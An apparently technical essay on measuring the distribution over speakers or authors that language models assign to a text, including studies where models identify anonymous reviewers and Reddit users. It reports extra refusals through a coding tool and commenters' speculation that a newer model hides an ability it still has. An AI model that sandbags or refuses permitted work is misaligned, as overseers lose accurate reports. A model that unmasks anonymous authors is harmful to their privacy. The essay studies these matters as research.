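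Desai and colleagues ran such a test on 18,677 texts that were either private or published after the models' training data ended. Fable 5.2 did best, naming the reviewer of 55.5% of the ICML 2020 reviews, the author of 32% of new short stories and novel excerpts, and the username behind 31% of Reddit comments. Results depended heavily on how familiar the model was with the author. They showed Fable 5.2 only the usernames and asked it to rate how familiar each one was. In the test with five runs, it named the right user in all five for 93% of comments by the users it rated most familiar, and for 0.4% of comments by users it rated unfamiliar.

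A model can also use a text's subject to identify its author. Given the full text of 34 recent research papers, Opus 5.5 named an author for 76% of them. Given only the title and abstract and asked to name two researchers working on the problem, it included an author for 53%. With public peer reviews, it identified 28% of reviewers from the full review but only 2% from the title and abstract of the reviewed paper.

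### Why a correct name is not a correct distribution

Suppose two models read Piper's column. One gives her a probability of 0.95 and spreads the rest over other journalists. The other gives her 0.30, Yglesias 0.28 and Alexander 0.25, and spreads the rest over other writers. Both count as correct because Piper is their top answer, but their probabilities differ on how strongly the passage points to her. Knowing who wrote one passage can't show which set of probabilities was more reasonable. To judge that, we have to compare the stated probabilities with how often the named writers turn out to be the author across many texts.

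Desai and colleagues made this comparison for the top name, on stories, papers, Reddit comments and public peer reviews. Fable 5.2's stated confidence averaged 17.5%, and it was right 27.0% of the time. Its confidence was still informative, since the quarter of its answers with a confidence of 25% or more were right 87% of the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's stated confidence averaged 42.8%, but it was right 5.4% of the time. An experimenter who took these numbers as p(c|x) would underestimate the top name's probability with Fable 5.2 and greatly overestimate it with DeepSeek.

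A model can be perfectly calibrated on its top name and still divide the remaining probability badly. If it states 0.4 for Piper and is right on 40% of such answers, it could still give the other 0.6 to the wrong people. The PersonaEval figures for the top two candidates provide some evidence about this, since models often ranked the true speaker second when their first choice was wrong. But a ranking doesn't show whether the second candidate should have received 0.3 or 0.05.

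### Probability words

A model may answer in words, for example that the speaker is probably a doctor and possibly a pharmacist. An experimenter then has to turn these words into numbers. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to rate 11 expressions of probability on a scale from 0 to 100, ten times each, and compared the ratings with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and their ratings were close to people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

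For the other expressions, the models' numbers were generally higher than people's. The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51 for models and 37 for people. The numbers for this word also varied the most from model to model, and people's answers vary too, with some near zero and others near 50. An experimenter who used the human scale could therefore record 0.37 for a candidate that the model would rate at 0.51.

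The converted probabilities may also not add up to 100%. If a model rates the doctor "likely" and the only other candidate "unlikely", the two probabilities add up to about 96% on the models' own scale and 85% on the human one.

Petridis and colleagues also checked whether models use the words consistently. They gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and later asked the same model to turn that word back into a number. The two numbers differed by 4.5 points on average for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25, and four small models did worse. Asking for an explanation with the number made most models more consistent with themselves but increased the differences between models. These tests all used the words on their own. In earlier work that Petridis and colleagues cite, models gave the same word a higher number when it was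 attached to a statement they believed, so a word's value could change with the candidate it describes. Asking for numbers from the start avoids the conversion but doesn't make the numbers accurate.

### What the answer measures

Asking the question changes the text that the model continues. Given only the note about the fever, a model would continue writing as the doctor, parent or pharmacist. When an experimenter asks who wrote the note, it becomes a quotation in a conversation where the assistant speaks next. In the terms of *the persona selection model*, the model answers as the assistant persona would, so the answer depends on the assistant's caution and manners as well as on any information the model has about the writer.

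Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 14 of 1,258 Reddit comments through the programming interface, but for 323 of the same comments through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Since the model was also the same, the extra refusals can't reflect a lack of knowledge about the writers.

*Claude doesn't know who you are*, a LessWrong post, describes a similar change between two versions of a model. Opus 4.7 had often recognised the post's author from short passages. Opus 4.8 refused to guess much more often, and its guesses were never right. Some commenters thought Anthropic had trained the model to hide an ability it still had. Another thought Opus 4.8 was less capable, citing lower scores on other benchmarks. Another reported one success from 500 words and one failure in which the model's first twenty guesses did not include the right name. Asking the assistant more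 questions would not easily settle whether the model was hiding the ability or had lost it. One commenter suggested giving a base model a blog post followed by "Posted by", which removes the assistant and lets an experimenter read the probability of a name directly.

The reasons a model gives are not a reliable guide either. Piper described many of the justifications as nonsense. For instance, ChatGPT attributed her college essay to someone who would go on to explain complex policy ideas. Desai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 4 Argon use web searches to check factual claims in explanations from itself and three other models. It found support for 96% of the claims it could assess. But even when a claim about an author is true, the model may have chosen the name for another reason.

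Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, given only a username and the forum, and then asked it who had written them. It recognised at least one of its imitations for 45% of the familiar users it had identified from real comments, and for 4% of the familiar users it had failed to identify. This suggests that identifying a speaker and writing as one draw on some of the same knowledge, although Opus 5.5 was judging its own work. However, PersonaEval found that two of ByteDance's Doubao models were worse at identifying speakers than the models they were based on, even though the company had trained them further to play characters.

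One argument for asking the model is that explicit reasoning uses the evidence better than a quick prediction does. In one PersonaEval dialogue, the hidden speaker mentions "Mr. Weasley". Ron Weasley would say "Dad", so this is evidence against him, but noticing it takes a step of inference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed it and gave Ron 0.85. Models trained to reason at length generally did better on the benchmark. QwQ-32B scored 54.0%, compared with 37.7% for Qwen2.5-32B, a model of the same size without that training. Desai and colleagues found the largest gains where the model had little knowledge to draw on. On Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 knew only slightly, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 44% at the highest, though there were only 19 such accounts. On very familiar accounts, more reasoning made almost no difference.

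The reply is convincing if the aim is to find out who wrote a text. But better reasoning can make the answer less representative of the speakers the model gives weight to when it continues the text. A model that works out from "Mr. Weasley" that Harry is speaking might still write the next line in Ron's voice if it continues the dialogue without reasoning first. Its stated distribution would then differ from the one in its sampled continuations. If the model also reasons before it writes the continuation, its conclusion about the speaker becomes part of the text it is continuing, which could bring the two distributions closer together.

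## Scoring candidate speakers by token probability

An experimenter who can see a model's token probabilities can score candidate speakers without having the model write an answer. In label scoring, the experimenter gives the model the text, adds a cue such as "Author:", and reads the probability that each candidate's name comes next. In likelihood scoring, the experimenter puts a description of each candidate in turn before the text and reads the probability of the whole text after that description. The experimenter then uses Bayes' rule to combine these likelihoods with a chosen prior.

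### Why the two scores can disagree

For the note about the fever, likelihood scoring runs the model on the text three times, after "A doctor wrote this note:", "A parent wrote this note:" and "A pharmacist wrote this note:". The log-probability of the note is the sum over its tokens:

log p(x|c) = Σ_t log p(x_t | d_c, x_1, …, x_(t−1))

Here d_c is the description of candidate c, and x_t is the token at position t in the text. Researchers add logarithms because the product of hundreds of small probabilities is too small to work with easily. The scores are in nats, and a lead of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

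If both scores came from a single joint distribution over speakers and texts, they would satisfy Bayes' rule, which for two candidates is

p(doctor|x) / p(parent|x) = [p(x|doctor) / p(x|parent)] × [p(doctor) / p(parent)]

In the earlier invented example, the likelihoods favour the doctor by 4 to 1 and the priors by 5 to 3. Their product is 20 to 3, which matches the posteriors. A language model's probabilities need not match in this way. They are consistent along any one string, read from left to right, but the note followed by "The speaker is a doctor" is a different string from "A doctor wrote this note:" followed by the note, and the rules of probability don't connect the two. Even a perfect predictor of its training documents could produce a mismatch, because the two orders tend to appear in different kinds of document. Signatures usually follow letters, for example, while bylines usually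 precede articles.

An experimenter can look for this inconsistency without knowing the model's prior, because the prior is the same for every text and cancels in a comparison of two texts. Suppose the label odds of doctor to parent are 8 to 1 after one note and 1 to 2 after another. These odds differ by a factor of 16, so the likelihood ratios for the two notes should too.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) directly compared the two orders, using questions about causes rather than speakers. Each question had two options. One asked whether a bar had closed because "it was crowded" or because "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 chose "it was crowded" when the reason came after the premise, but "it was 3 AM" when the reason came first and the model scored the premise. Over the whole set, the largest GPT-3 was right 85.2% of the time in the original order and 83.6% in the reverse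 order, so the two orders can have similar accuracy even when they give different answers to the same question.

Holtzman and colleagues also corrected for each option's baseline probability, using a method described below, which should make the two orders agree if the model is consistent. The correction raised accuracy in the original order to 89.2% and left accuracy in the reverse order at 83.6%, so the model still chose differently on at least 5.6% of the questions. They attribute the remaining gap partly to the rewording, since "so" and "because" are not perfect opposites. Newer models may be more consistent than GPT-3, but next-token training doesn't guarantee it.

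### Label probabilities after the text

In 2024, researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo text samples of about 300 words, each written in 2012 by a different user of the dating site OKCupid. They followed each sample with a question, such as whether the writer was male or female, and read the probabilities the model gave to the one-word answers. They scored these probabilities with the Brier score and compared them with a baseline that always gave each group a probability equal to its share of the population. The model clearly beat the baseline on gender, education and ethnicity, but did no better on age and sexuality. It gave the higher probability to the correct gender for 86% of the writers, and its accuracy on gender was still about 80% on student essays too recent to be in its training data.

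The poor result on age may have come from the model's prior. The site's users were mostly young, but the model was trained on text by writers of all ages and may have started with too high a probability for older authors. A label probability already includes the model's prior, and the experimenter can't substitute a different one without also estimating the model's.

With a base model, the cue can be part of an ordinary document. The writer janus showed that the GPT-4 base model could name the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, with 92% confidence, from a 300-word comment. Gwern got the same result by pasting in a new comment followed by a date and "Author:", which the model continued with "Gwern Branwen" or "gwern". A strong prior could also produce this answer, as with Kelsey Piper's column. Gwern has noted that the name comes up easily when the base model discusses language models.

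Commercial services often return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. In the OKCupid experiment, the top five nearly always included every label, but most names on a list of fifty would be missing. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) describes an absent continuation as "unknown, not impossible", so a missing name should not be recorded as having zero probability.

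Labels don't have to be names. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, use them to judge whether a reply fits a given persona. Their method, PRISM, examines how the reply frames the task, what stance it takes towards the other person, and its linguistic style. For each of these, the model sees three lettered options written for that persona. If the persona is highly agreeable, the options for stance are, in short, warm, unclear and blunt. PRISM shuffles the options, reads the log-probability s(y) of each label y, and normalises over the three:

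q(y) = exp(s(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(s(y′))

The final score is the probability of the option that matches the persona, averaged over the three questions.

The hardest of the paper's three benchmarks compares each correct match between persona and reply with two near misses, such as a reply written for a different trait. With PRISM, the open-weight model Qwen2.5 ranked the correct match above both near misses in 68.2% of cases. It did so in only 36.5% of cases when it wrote a single overall rating instead, and GPT-5.4's overall ratings did so in 44.6%. Part of PRISM's advantage comes from its finer resolution, because written ratings often tie and a tie counts as a failure. About 16% of Qwen2.5's written ratings seem to have been ties on an easier benchmark that compares pairs, if the paper's pairwise score counts a tie as half a success. GPT-5.4's ratings did slightly better than Qwen2.5 with PRISM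 on the hard benchmark when scored by AUC (78.0 to 76.0), a measure of overall ranking that penalizes ties less. PRISM also breaks one judgment into three, so token probabilities may not account for all of its gain.

PRISM gives each persona its own set of options, so its scores are not a posterior over speakers. A reply can score 0.9 for two personas at once. Normalising also hides how much probability the model gave to anything other than the three labels. Raw probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 give the same result as 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01.

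### When the verdict depends on who is asked

A post-trained model can read a text while playing a persona, and this can change its label probabilities. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to play each of 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare, and to summarise 30 news articles in one sentence each. The model then read the summaries as each of the 22 characters and as the ordinary assistant. Each time, it was asked who had written the summary, and the probability of the answer "Me" was recorded. These probabilities form a matrix of 23 readers by 22 writers.

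For every writer, the average probability of "Me" was highest when the reader was the same character as the writer. These matching pairs averaged 0.78. Asking each character the question and choosing the one with the highest average would therefore identify all 22 writers from their 30 summaries.

The probabilities themselves are harder to interpret. As the pirate, the model answered "Me" to the dragon's summaries with probability 0.97. The dragon's probability for its own summaries must be at least as high, so the probabilities for these two candidates alone add up to more than 1.9. As the dragon, the model gave only 0.30 to having written the pirate's summaries. As the ordinary assistant, it gave 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's.

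G. suggests that the model compares only two hypotheses, that the current character wrote the text and that the assistant did. To test this, G. measured how predictable each summary was to each character and to the assistant, using the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. For characters unlike the assistant, the best guide to whether they claimed a summary was how much more predictable it was to them than to the assistant. On this account, the pirate claims the dragon's summaries because they suit a pirate better than they suit an assistant, and the model doesn't compare the pirate with the dragon. G. also repeated the comparison with each of the other characters in place of the assistant. The assistant was still among the three best comparisons for seven of the eight most distinctive characters, but it was a poor comparison for characters who resembled it.

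The evidence is correlational. A rule that chose the predictor by a reader's distance from the assistant worked only moderately well on readers left out of the fitting, where its predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the actual answers. Predictability can't be the whole explanation, because the assistant almost never claimed famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence, which it predicted very easily. But if G. is right about the comparison, changing the reader changes the candidate set. The pirate's 0.97 and the dragon's 0.30 would then measure different things, and neither would be the probability that a particular character, out of all 22, wrote the text.

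### Likelihoods from samples of writing

Likelihood scoring needs a description of each candidate, which can be a sample of the candidate's writing. Hu, Zheng and Huang (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Authorship Attribution*, built a prompt for each candidate from one text by that candidate, a sentence introducing the next text as the same author's, and the unknown text. They summed the log-probabilities of the unknown text's tokens in each prompt, then applied Bayes' rule with equal priors.

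In one example, a film review of about 320 words scored −958.41 after one reviewer's sample and −964.51 after another's. The difference of 6.1 nats, only about 0.02 nats per word, gives odds of about 446 to 1 for the first reviewer, or a posterior of 0.998.

The base model Llama-3-70B picked the right author out of ten for 85 of 100 film reviews and 82 of 100 blog posts. With 50 candidate reviewers, its accuracy was 76%. These error rates of 15% or more suggest that the method's posteriors are overconfident. If they were calibrated and the top candidate typically led by 6 nats, the method would make about one mistake in 450 texts with two candidates.

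In the same experiments, the post-trained version of Llama-3-70B named the right film reviewer 31% of the time when asked, while likelihood scoring with the same model was right 79% of the time. The tests by Desai and colleagues show that newer models are much better at naming authors, so this gap may have narrowed. Post-training changes the probabilities that likelihood scoring depends on, and on the film reviews the method was 6 to 13 percentage points more accurate with base models than with their chat-tuned versions.

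Strictly, these are likelihoods given a sample of writing, and Hu and colleagues have to assume that the sample is enough to identify its author. If several people could have written a short review, the model's prediction after reading it is a mixture of what all of them might write, which moves the scores of similar authors closer together.

A sample also reveals what its author writes about. *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove this information. A model first rewrites every text in a neutral style. The prompt then shows the candidate's text in neutral and original versions, followed by the neutral version of the unknown text. The candidate's score is the average log-probability of the unknown text's original wording given this prompt. Since the neutral version already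 supplies most of the content, the candidate's example should mainly help predict the style.

On English fan fiction from a 2019 competition, this method identified 89.0% of authors when it used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 72.4% when it used a 1-billion-parameter one. The best system trained specifically to compare writing styles identified 76.1%. On a noisier set of corporate emails, the best version of the method identified no more than 24% of authors, though it still beat the other systems.

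Removing the effect of subject matter makes sense for detecting a writer's style, but it discards evidence a model would use when continuing a text. Doctors write about fevers more often than most people do, so a text about fevers is more likely to be by a doctor. A score that ignored this would estimate the model's distribution over speakers less accurately, even if it identified authors better.

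Other researchers train a separate copy of a model on each candidate's writing and compare how well the copies predict the text. The review *Trends and Challenges in Authorship Analysis* (2025) reports that scores from GPT-2 beat the previous best method on one collection of blogs, but counting short sequences, known as n-grams, did better on another dataset. Training separate copies requires much more writing from each candidate, and it measures the trained copies rather than the original model's response to a prompt.

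### A posterior over 2,058 personas

Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*, apply Bayes' rule to a far larger set of 2,058 candidates, each a profile of a real American based on answers to more than 500 questions. They had GPT-5-mini estimate how likely each profile was to give each of four answers to 91 questions from an international survey of values. The method is mostly the same as likelihood scoring, but it takes the likelihoods from these estimated answer distributions instead of summing the token probabilities of free text.

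When a new person answers some of the questions, each profile's weight becomes its prior multiplied by the probabilities it assigned to those answers. The weighted profiles then predict the person's answers to five other questions. Wang and colleagues learned the prior from about 70,000 respondents and tested the predictions on 17,692 others. They measured log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual answer, so lower is better. Assigning equal probability to all four answers would score 1.386.

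For simulated people drawn from the profiles, predictions generally improved with each additional question. For real people, a fixed list of 20 questions gave a log loss of 0.977, but asking all 86 worsened it to 0.998. No real respondent exactly matches any of the 2,058 profiles, and Wang and colleagues suggest that extra answers can mislead a model whose candidates are wrong.

They also merged the profiles into 200 prototypes, which hardly changed the predictions, so good predictions don't single out one candidate set.

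### Competing wordings and unequal descriptions

A label's probability is the probability of one particular wording, and the same speaker can be described in several ways. In an example from Holtzman and colleagues, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous country in North America but ranks "Canada" above "U.S. of A.". Both names for the United States are correct, but "U.S. of A." is a much rarer string. Similarly, "doctor", "physician" and "GP" split the probability of one kind of speaker, and "Gwern Branwen" and "gwern" split the probability of one person.

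The obvious remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the wordings that mean the same thing. Dixon illustrates this with a patient assessment. One prompt gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, while a reworded prompt gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but the total for an urgent case stays at 0.60. The experimenter has to group the phrases before seeing the results, and should report how much probability fell on phrases outside every group. Another approach is to shift more of the model's probability onto the listed options, but Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues found in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that this doesn't reliably help.

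Adding up wordings doesn't stop a frequent name from having a head start. Baseline subtraction is meant to remove this advantage. The experimenter measures each label's probability after the cue alone, without the text, and subtracts its logarithm:

score(c) = log p(label_c | x, cue) − log p(label_c | cue)

For a model that obeyed Bayes' rule, this would be the log of the ratio of posterior to prior. In the doctor example, rescaling these ratios to add up to 1 lowers the doctor from 0.741 to 0.571 and raises the parent to 0.143 and the pharmacist to 0.286. The rescaled numbers are what the posterior would be if all three candidates had the same prior.

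Subtracting the baseline substantially changes what the scores mean. It removes the head start that a famous writer's name gets. Some of that head start may be an artefact of how often the name appears online, but some may be a reasonable expectation, because famous writers produce more of the text that a model sees. In tests by Holtzman and colleagues, subtraction was the best or joint best method for the largest GPT-3 on 62.5% of the datasets, but it reduced accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on one set of school science questions. They think the correct answers in that set were often stock phrases, so the baseline carried useful information. The result also depends on the cue, since GPT-3's estimates of a phrase's probability without any context varied wildly.

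Labels also differ in length. Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so long names tend to score lower. Length normalisation replaces the sum of the log-probabilities with their average per token, but this can overcorrect. Suppose one name is a single token with probability 0.10, and another has two tokens with probabilities 0.05 and 0.90. The two-token name has a total probability of 0.045, less than half that of the single token, but its geometric mean is 0.21 per token, so it ranks higher after normalisation. This happens with many full names because the surname is easy to predict after the first name. The averaged scores are also no longer the log-probabilities of the names, so converting them to percentages doesn't produce a posterior.

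Likelihood scoring avoids the competition between wordings because the model always scores the same text. In the bar example, "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM" have log-probabilities of about −16 and −20 as reasons, so the first is about 55 times as probable as the second. When either reason comes before the statement that the bar closed, that statement has a log-probability of about −12.

The description can still bias the result. "A doctor who often writes to parents about fevers" would raise the likelihood of the note partly because it contains the word "fevers". It also describes a smaller group than "a doctor" does, so it should have a lower prior. Equal priors give an unfair advantage to the candidate with the most relevant detail. An experimenter can reduce the problem by using descriptions of similar length and detail and averaging over several versions of each. The words connecting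 the description to the text can matter too. When Hu and colleagues removed the sentence saying that both texts had the same author, accuracy fell from 85% to 70%, although different versions of that sentence gave similar results.

### Small errors over many tokens

Likelihood scoring adds up errors from every token along with the evidence. Suppose one description raises the log-probability of each token by 0.05 nats for a reason unrelated to the speaker, such as using the same spelling conventions as the text. Each token becomes about 5% more probable. Over 200 tokens, this adds up to 10 nats, or odds of about 22,000 to 1 favoring that description.

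Errors that vary independently from token to token do much less harm because they partly cancel. If each error is typically 0.05 nats, the total over 200 tokens is typically about 0.7 nats, or odds of 2 to 1. Consistent bias is therefore the main danger, and longer texts make it worse.

Tempering reduces the effect by raising each likelihood to a power β between 0 and 1:

p_β(c|x) ∝ p(c) × p(x|c)^β

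The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to sum to 1. The table shows how different powers change one candidate's 10-nat lead over another when their priors are equal.

| Power β | Odds | Posterior of the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,026 to 1 | 0.99995 |
| 0.5 | 148 to 1 | 0.993 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.731 |
| 1/200 | 1.05 to 1 | 0.512 |

The last row is the same as averaging the log-probabilities over the 200 tokens. Applying length normalisation to the text rather than the label is therefore an extreme form of tempering, because it counts the whole note as one token's worth of evidence. With equal priors, every positive power ranks the candidates in the same order, so accuracy can't show which power is right. If the priors are unequal, the prior determines the top candidate in more cases when the power is low.

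Tempering also weakens good evidence as much as bad. A tempered posterior no longer follows from the likelihoods by Bayes' rule, unless there is an independent reason to think the text contains less evidence than its token count suggests.

Wang and colleagues tested a related adjustment on 10,000 real respondents, using a temperature, as in sampling, to sharpen or flatten every profile's answer probabilities. They also tried giving each profile's favourite answer a probability of 0.9 and dividing the rest among the other three. The table gives the log loss for a fixed list of questions.

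| Answer probabilities | 5 questions | 20 questions | 86 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.022 | 0.962 | 0.979 |
| Sharpened (temperature 0.5) | 1.005 | 1.021 | 1.085 |
| Flattened (temperature 2) | 1.097 | 1.074 | 1.069 |
| One favourite answer at 0.9 | 1.029 | 1.291 | 1.472 |

When each profile has a single favourite answer, a response that matches the favourite of only one of two profiles multiplies the odds in that profile's favour by 27. The weights soon concentrate on one profile, and later answers are unlikely to correct an early mistake. After 86 questions, the predictions were worse than giving all four answers equal probability. Sharpening caused the same problem, but less severely.

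Flattening did not help either, but this is weak evidence against tempering a posterior, because the temperature flattened the predictions for the five target questions as well as the profile weights. A fairer test would temper only the weights.

### Calibration on known authors

An experimenter with texts by known authors can choose the power β that makes the posteriors fit best, or fit a more flexible correction. In the OKCupid experiment, the researchers used isotonic regression, which adjusts probabilities to match observed frequencies without reversing their order. This significantly improved the Brier score for three of the five traits but did not improve accuracy.

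Dixon argues that even grouped phrase probabilities shouldn't count as a posterior until someone has calibrated them and checked them on new cases. In the patient example, calibration might turn the 0.60 for urgent phrases into a 0.51 probability that the case is urgent. In tests on market reports and on simulations with exact posteriors, Dixon found that calibrated phrase probabilities were more informative than the numbers the same model wrote out. They were mostly stable when the prompt was paraphrased, though the order of the evidence still affected them.

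Known authors can also help a method decide that none of the candidates wrote a text. Subtracting the same baseline from every candidate's score for a text doesn't change the posterior, but it matters when one cutoff applies to many texts, because some texts are harder to predict than others under every candidate. Miralles-González and colleagues therefore standardise the scores for each text by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. They then use a small set of texts with known answers to choose the score below which the method rejects every candidate. On the 2019 fan fiction, accuracy was 76.1% when the true author could be missing from the list, compared with 89.0% when the author was always on it.

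One study tested two baselines for deciding whether two texts have the same author. The first is the text's score without any example of the candidate's writing, and the second comes from ten "anchor" texts by various authors. With the largest model, using anchors raised the average F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false matches, from 70.3% to 74.9%. However, the anchors came from the same collection as the test texts, which isn't feasible in real use, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. Standardised scores and scores relative to anchors also depend on who else is in the comparison, so changing the list can change a candidate's score.

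Calibration can fail when the new texts differ from the ones used to fit it. A correction fitted to film reviews may not suit doctors' letters, and one fitted to famous writers may be badly wrong for people who rarely appear in the model's training data.

Calibration against true authors can also move the estimate away from the distribution that shapes the model's continuations. Suppose a model continues notes of a certain kind as if there were a 0.95 probability that a doctor wrote them, but doctors wrote only 70% of such notes. A calibrated score of 0.70 is more accurate about who wrote the notes but describes the model less accurately than 0.95 does.

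## Counting the characters in sampled continuations

Counting estimates the distribution over speakers from the text a model writes. The experimenter fixes a passage, has the model continue it N times in separate runs, identifies the speaker in each continuation, and reports each candidate's share of the continuations. The runs use temperature 1 and no truncation, so the program draws every token with the probability the model gives it. The method works even with a model that returns only text. The shares may or may not amount to a posterior over speakers.

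For the note about the fever, one continuation might give the surgery's opening hours and another might end "Love, Mum". A continuation can also introduce a patient who replies to the note, so whoever sorts the continuations has to identify who wrote the note itself. A post-trained model may answer the note as the assistant instead of continuing it, so counting the speakers of ordinary text usually requires a base model.

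The shares vary by chance from one set of runs to the next. If a candidate's true share is p, the standard error of the counted share is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/N)

For the doctor, with p = 0.741, the standard error is 0.044 with 100 continuations and 0.014 with 1,000. About 95% of experiments with 100 continuations would put the doctor between 0.65 and 0.83. Halving the error takes four times as many continuations. Rare characters are easy to miss, and one with a probability of 0.01 is absent from 37% of sets of 100 continuations. If a candidate never appears in N continuations, its probability could be as high as about 3/N, or 0.03 for 100 continuations.

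### Recognising a speaker from generated text

The formula assumes that the sorting is always right. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, provide a test of this where the right answer is known. They simulated a social network of AI agents. Each agent had a persona copied from a real account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and its prompt included the account's name, biography and up to five old posts. Five open-weight models wrote 145,090 posts and comments. A simple classifier using only words, word pairs and short strings of characters picked the right persona out of 43 for 32.6% of single texts, compared with 2.3% for guessing. With a separate classifier for each model, accuracy ranged from 22.3% for Qwen3-32B to 50.8% for Gemma-4-31B.

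Classification was much more accurate with more text. When Roytburg and Ippolito combined all of an agent's posts, a similar classifier was right 73% of the time, and one based on a neural network's representation of meaning was right 83%. Separate continuations may have different speakers, so an experimenter can't combine them in this way, but can make each one longer.

A classifier that used only writing style was right for 22% of agents, so most of the recognition came from what the personas wrote about. Continuations of a single passage share much of their subject, which could make their speakers harder to tell apart. But a doctor, a parent and a pharmacist are easier to tell apart than 43 personas.

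### Correcting for classifier mistakes

A confusion matrix records how often a classifier assigns each true speaker to each candidate. The numbers in this one are invented.

| True speaker | Classified as doctor | Classified as parent | Classified as pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Parent | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Pharmacist | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

If the true shares are 0.741, 0.111 and 0.148, this classifier will report about 0.643, 0.144 and 0.213. It overcounts pharmacists because there are many doctors and it mistakes 15% of them for pharmacists. Each reported share is a sum over the true speakers:

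reported share of j = Σ_c M(c, j) × true share of c

Here M(c, j) is the entry in row c and column j. With three candidates, this gives three equations in three unknowns, and solving them recovers the true shares. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls the method adjusted classify and count.

With only two classes, such as doctor and anyone else, the solution is a short formula, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for correcting the verdicts of a language model:

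true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the proportion of doctors that the classifier labels as doctors, and specificity is the proportion of other speakers that it labels as not doctors. If sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity is 0.8, a reported share of 0.719 becomes 0.741 after correction.

The division also enlarges the sampling error. In this example the denominator is 0.7, so a standard error of 0.045 grows to 0.064. If the classifier were right only 55% of the time on each class, the denominator would be 0.1 and the error would grow tenfold. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability. Corrected shares can also fall below 0 or above 1. Researchers can cut them off at those limits and rescale them, or search for the valid shares that best fit the equations.

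To estimate the matrix, an experimenter needs continuations with known speakers, which can be sampled, for example, by putting "A doctor wrote this note:" before the passage. These continuations may be more stereotyped than the ones in the main experiment, which would make the classifier look more accurate than it is. They should also come from the same model as in the main experiment. Roytburg and Ippolito's classifier correctly identified which of the five models had written a text 92% of the time. When they averaged the texts for each pairing of model and persona, the closest match to each average was usually a different persona written by the same model.

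Some continuations don't reveal the speaker, and leaving them out can distort the shares. Suppose 90% of the parent's continuations identify the writer, perhaps by an affectionate sign-off, but only half of the doctor's and pharmacist's do. Dropping the unclear ones raises the parent's share from 0.111 to 0.184. Adding an "unclear" column to the confusion matrix avoids this.

### How temperature and truncation change the counts

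The effect of temperature is easiest to calculate when the first token identifies the speaker and each candidate has only one possible first token. A temperature of 0.5 then squares the three probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. The posteriors of 20/27, 3/27 and 4/27 become 400/425, 9/425 and 16/425.

| Setting | Doctor | Parent | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.741 | 0.111 | 0.148 |
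| Temperature 0.5 | 0.941 | 0.021 | 0.038 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.545 | 0.211 | 0.244 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.8 | 0.833 | 0 | 0.167 |

A low temperature doesn't always favour the most probable speaker. Suppose the doctor has 20 possible first words, each with probability 1/27, while the parent and the pharmacist still have one each. At temperature 0.5, the doctor's share falls from 0.741 to 0.444, and the pharmacist's rises from 0.148 to 0.356. At temperature 0, where the program always takes the most probable token, every continuation would come from the pharmacist.

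Most speakers emerge over many tokens, and sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares and rescales the probabilities at each token separately. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that this differs from squaring the probabilities of whole texts, because it doesn't account for how each token's probability is divided among the texts it could lead to. In an example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), answers that begin with a token after which the rest is uncertain make up 30.8% of samples at temperature 0.5. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers would reduce that to 21.3%.

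For example, suppose the speaker answering a yes-or-no questionnaire has a 0.6 probability of being someone who says yes 70% of the time, and a 0.4 probability of being someone who says yes 30% of the time. At temperature 0.5, about 65% of long continuations settle on the first speaker, compared with 69% if a single token had determined the speaker. The lower temperature also exaggerates the characters. In continuations that settle on the first speaker, about 84% of later answers are yes, instead of 70%, so a classifier calibrated at temperature 1 could misjudge them. A temperature other than 1 can raise a speaker's share by a lot or a little, or lower it, so counts at that temperature alone aren't enough to recover the shares at temperature 1.

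Top-p truncation keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their total probability reaches a chosen value. In the table, the tokens for the doctor and the pharmacist total 0.889, so with a value of 0.8 the parent never appears, however many runs are sampled. Truncation applies at every token, so it can also remove a character whose typical words are always among the less likely options.

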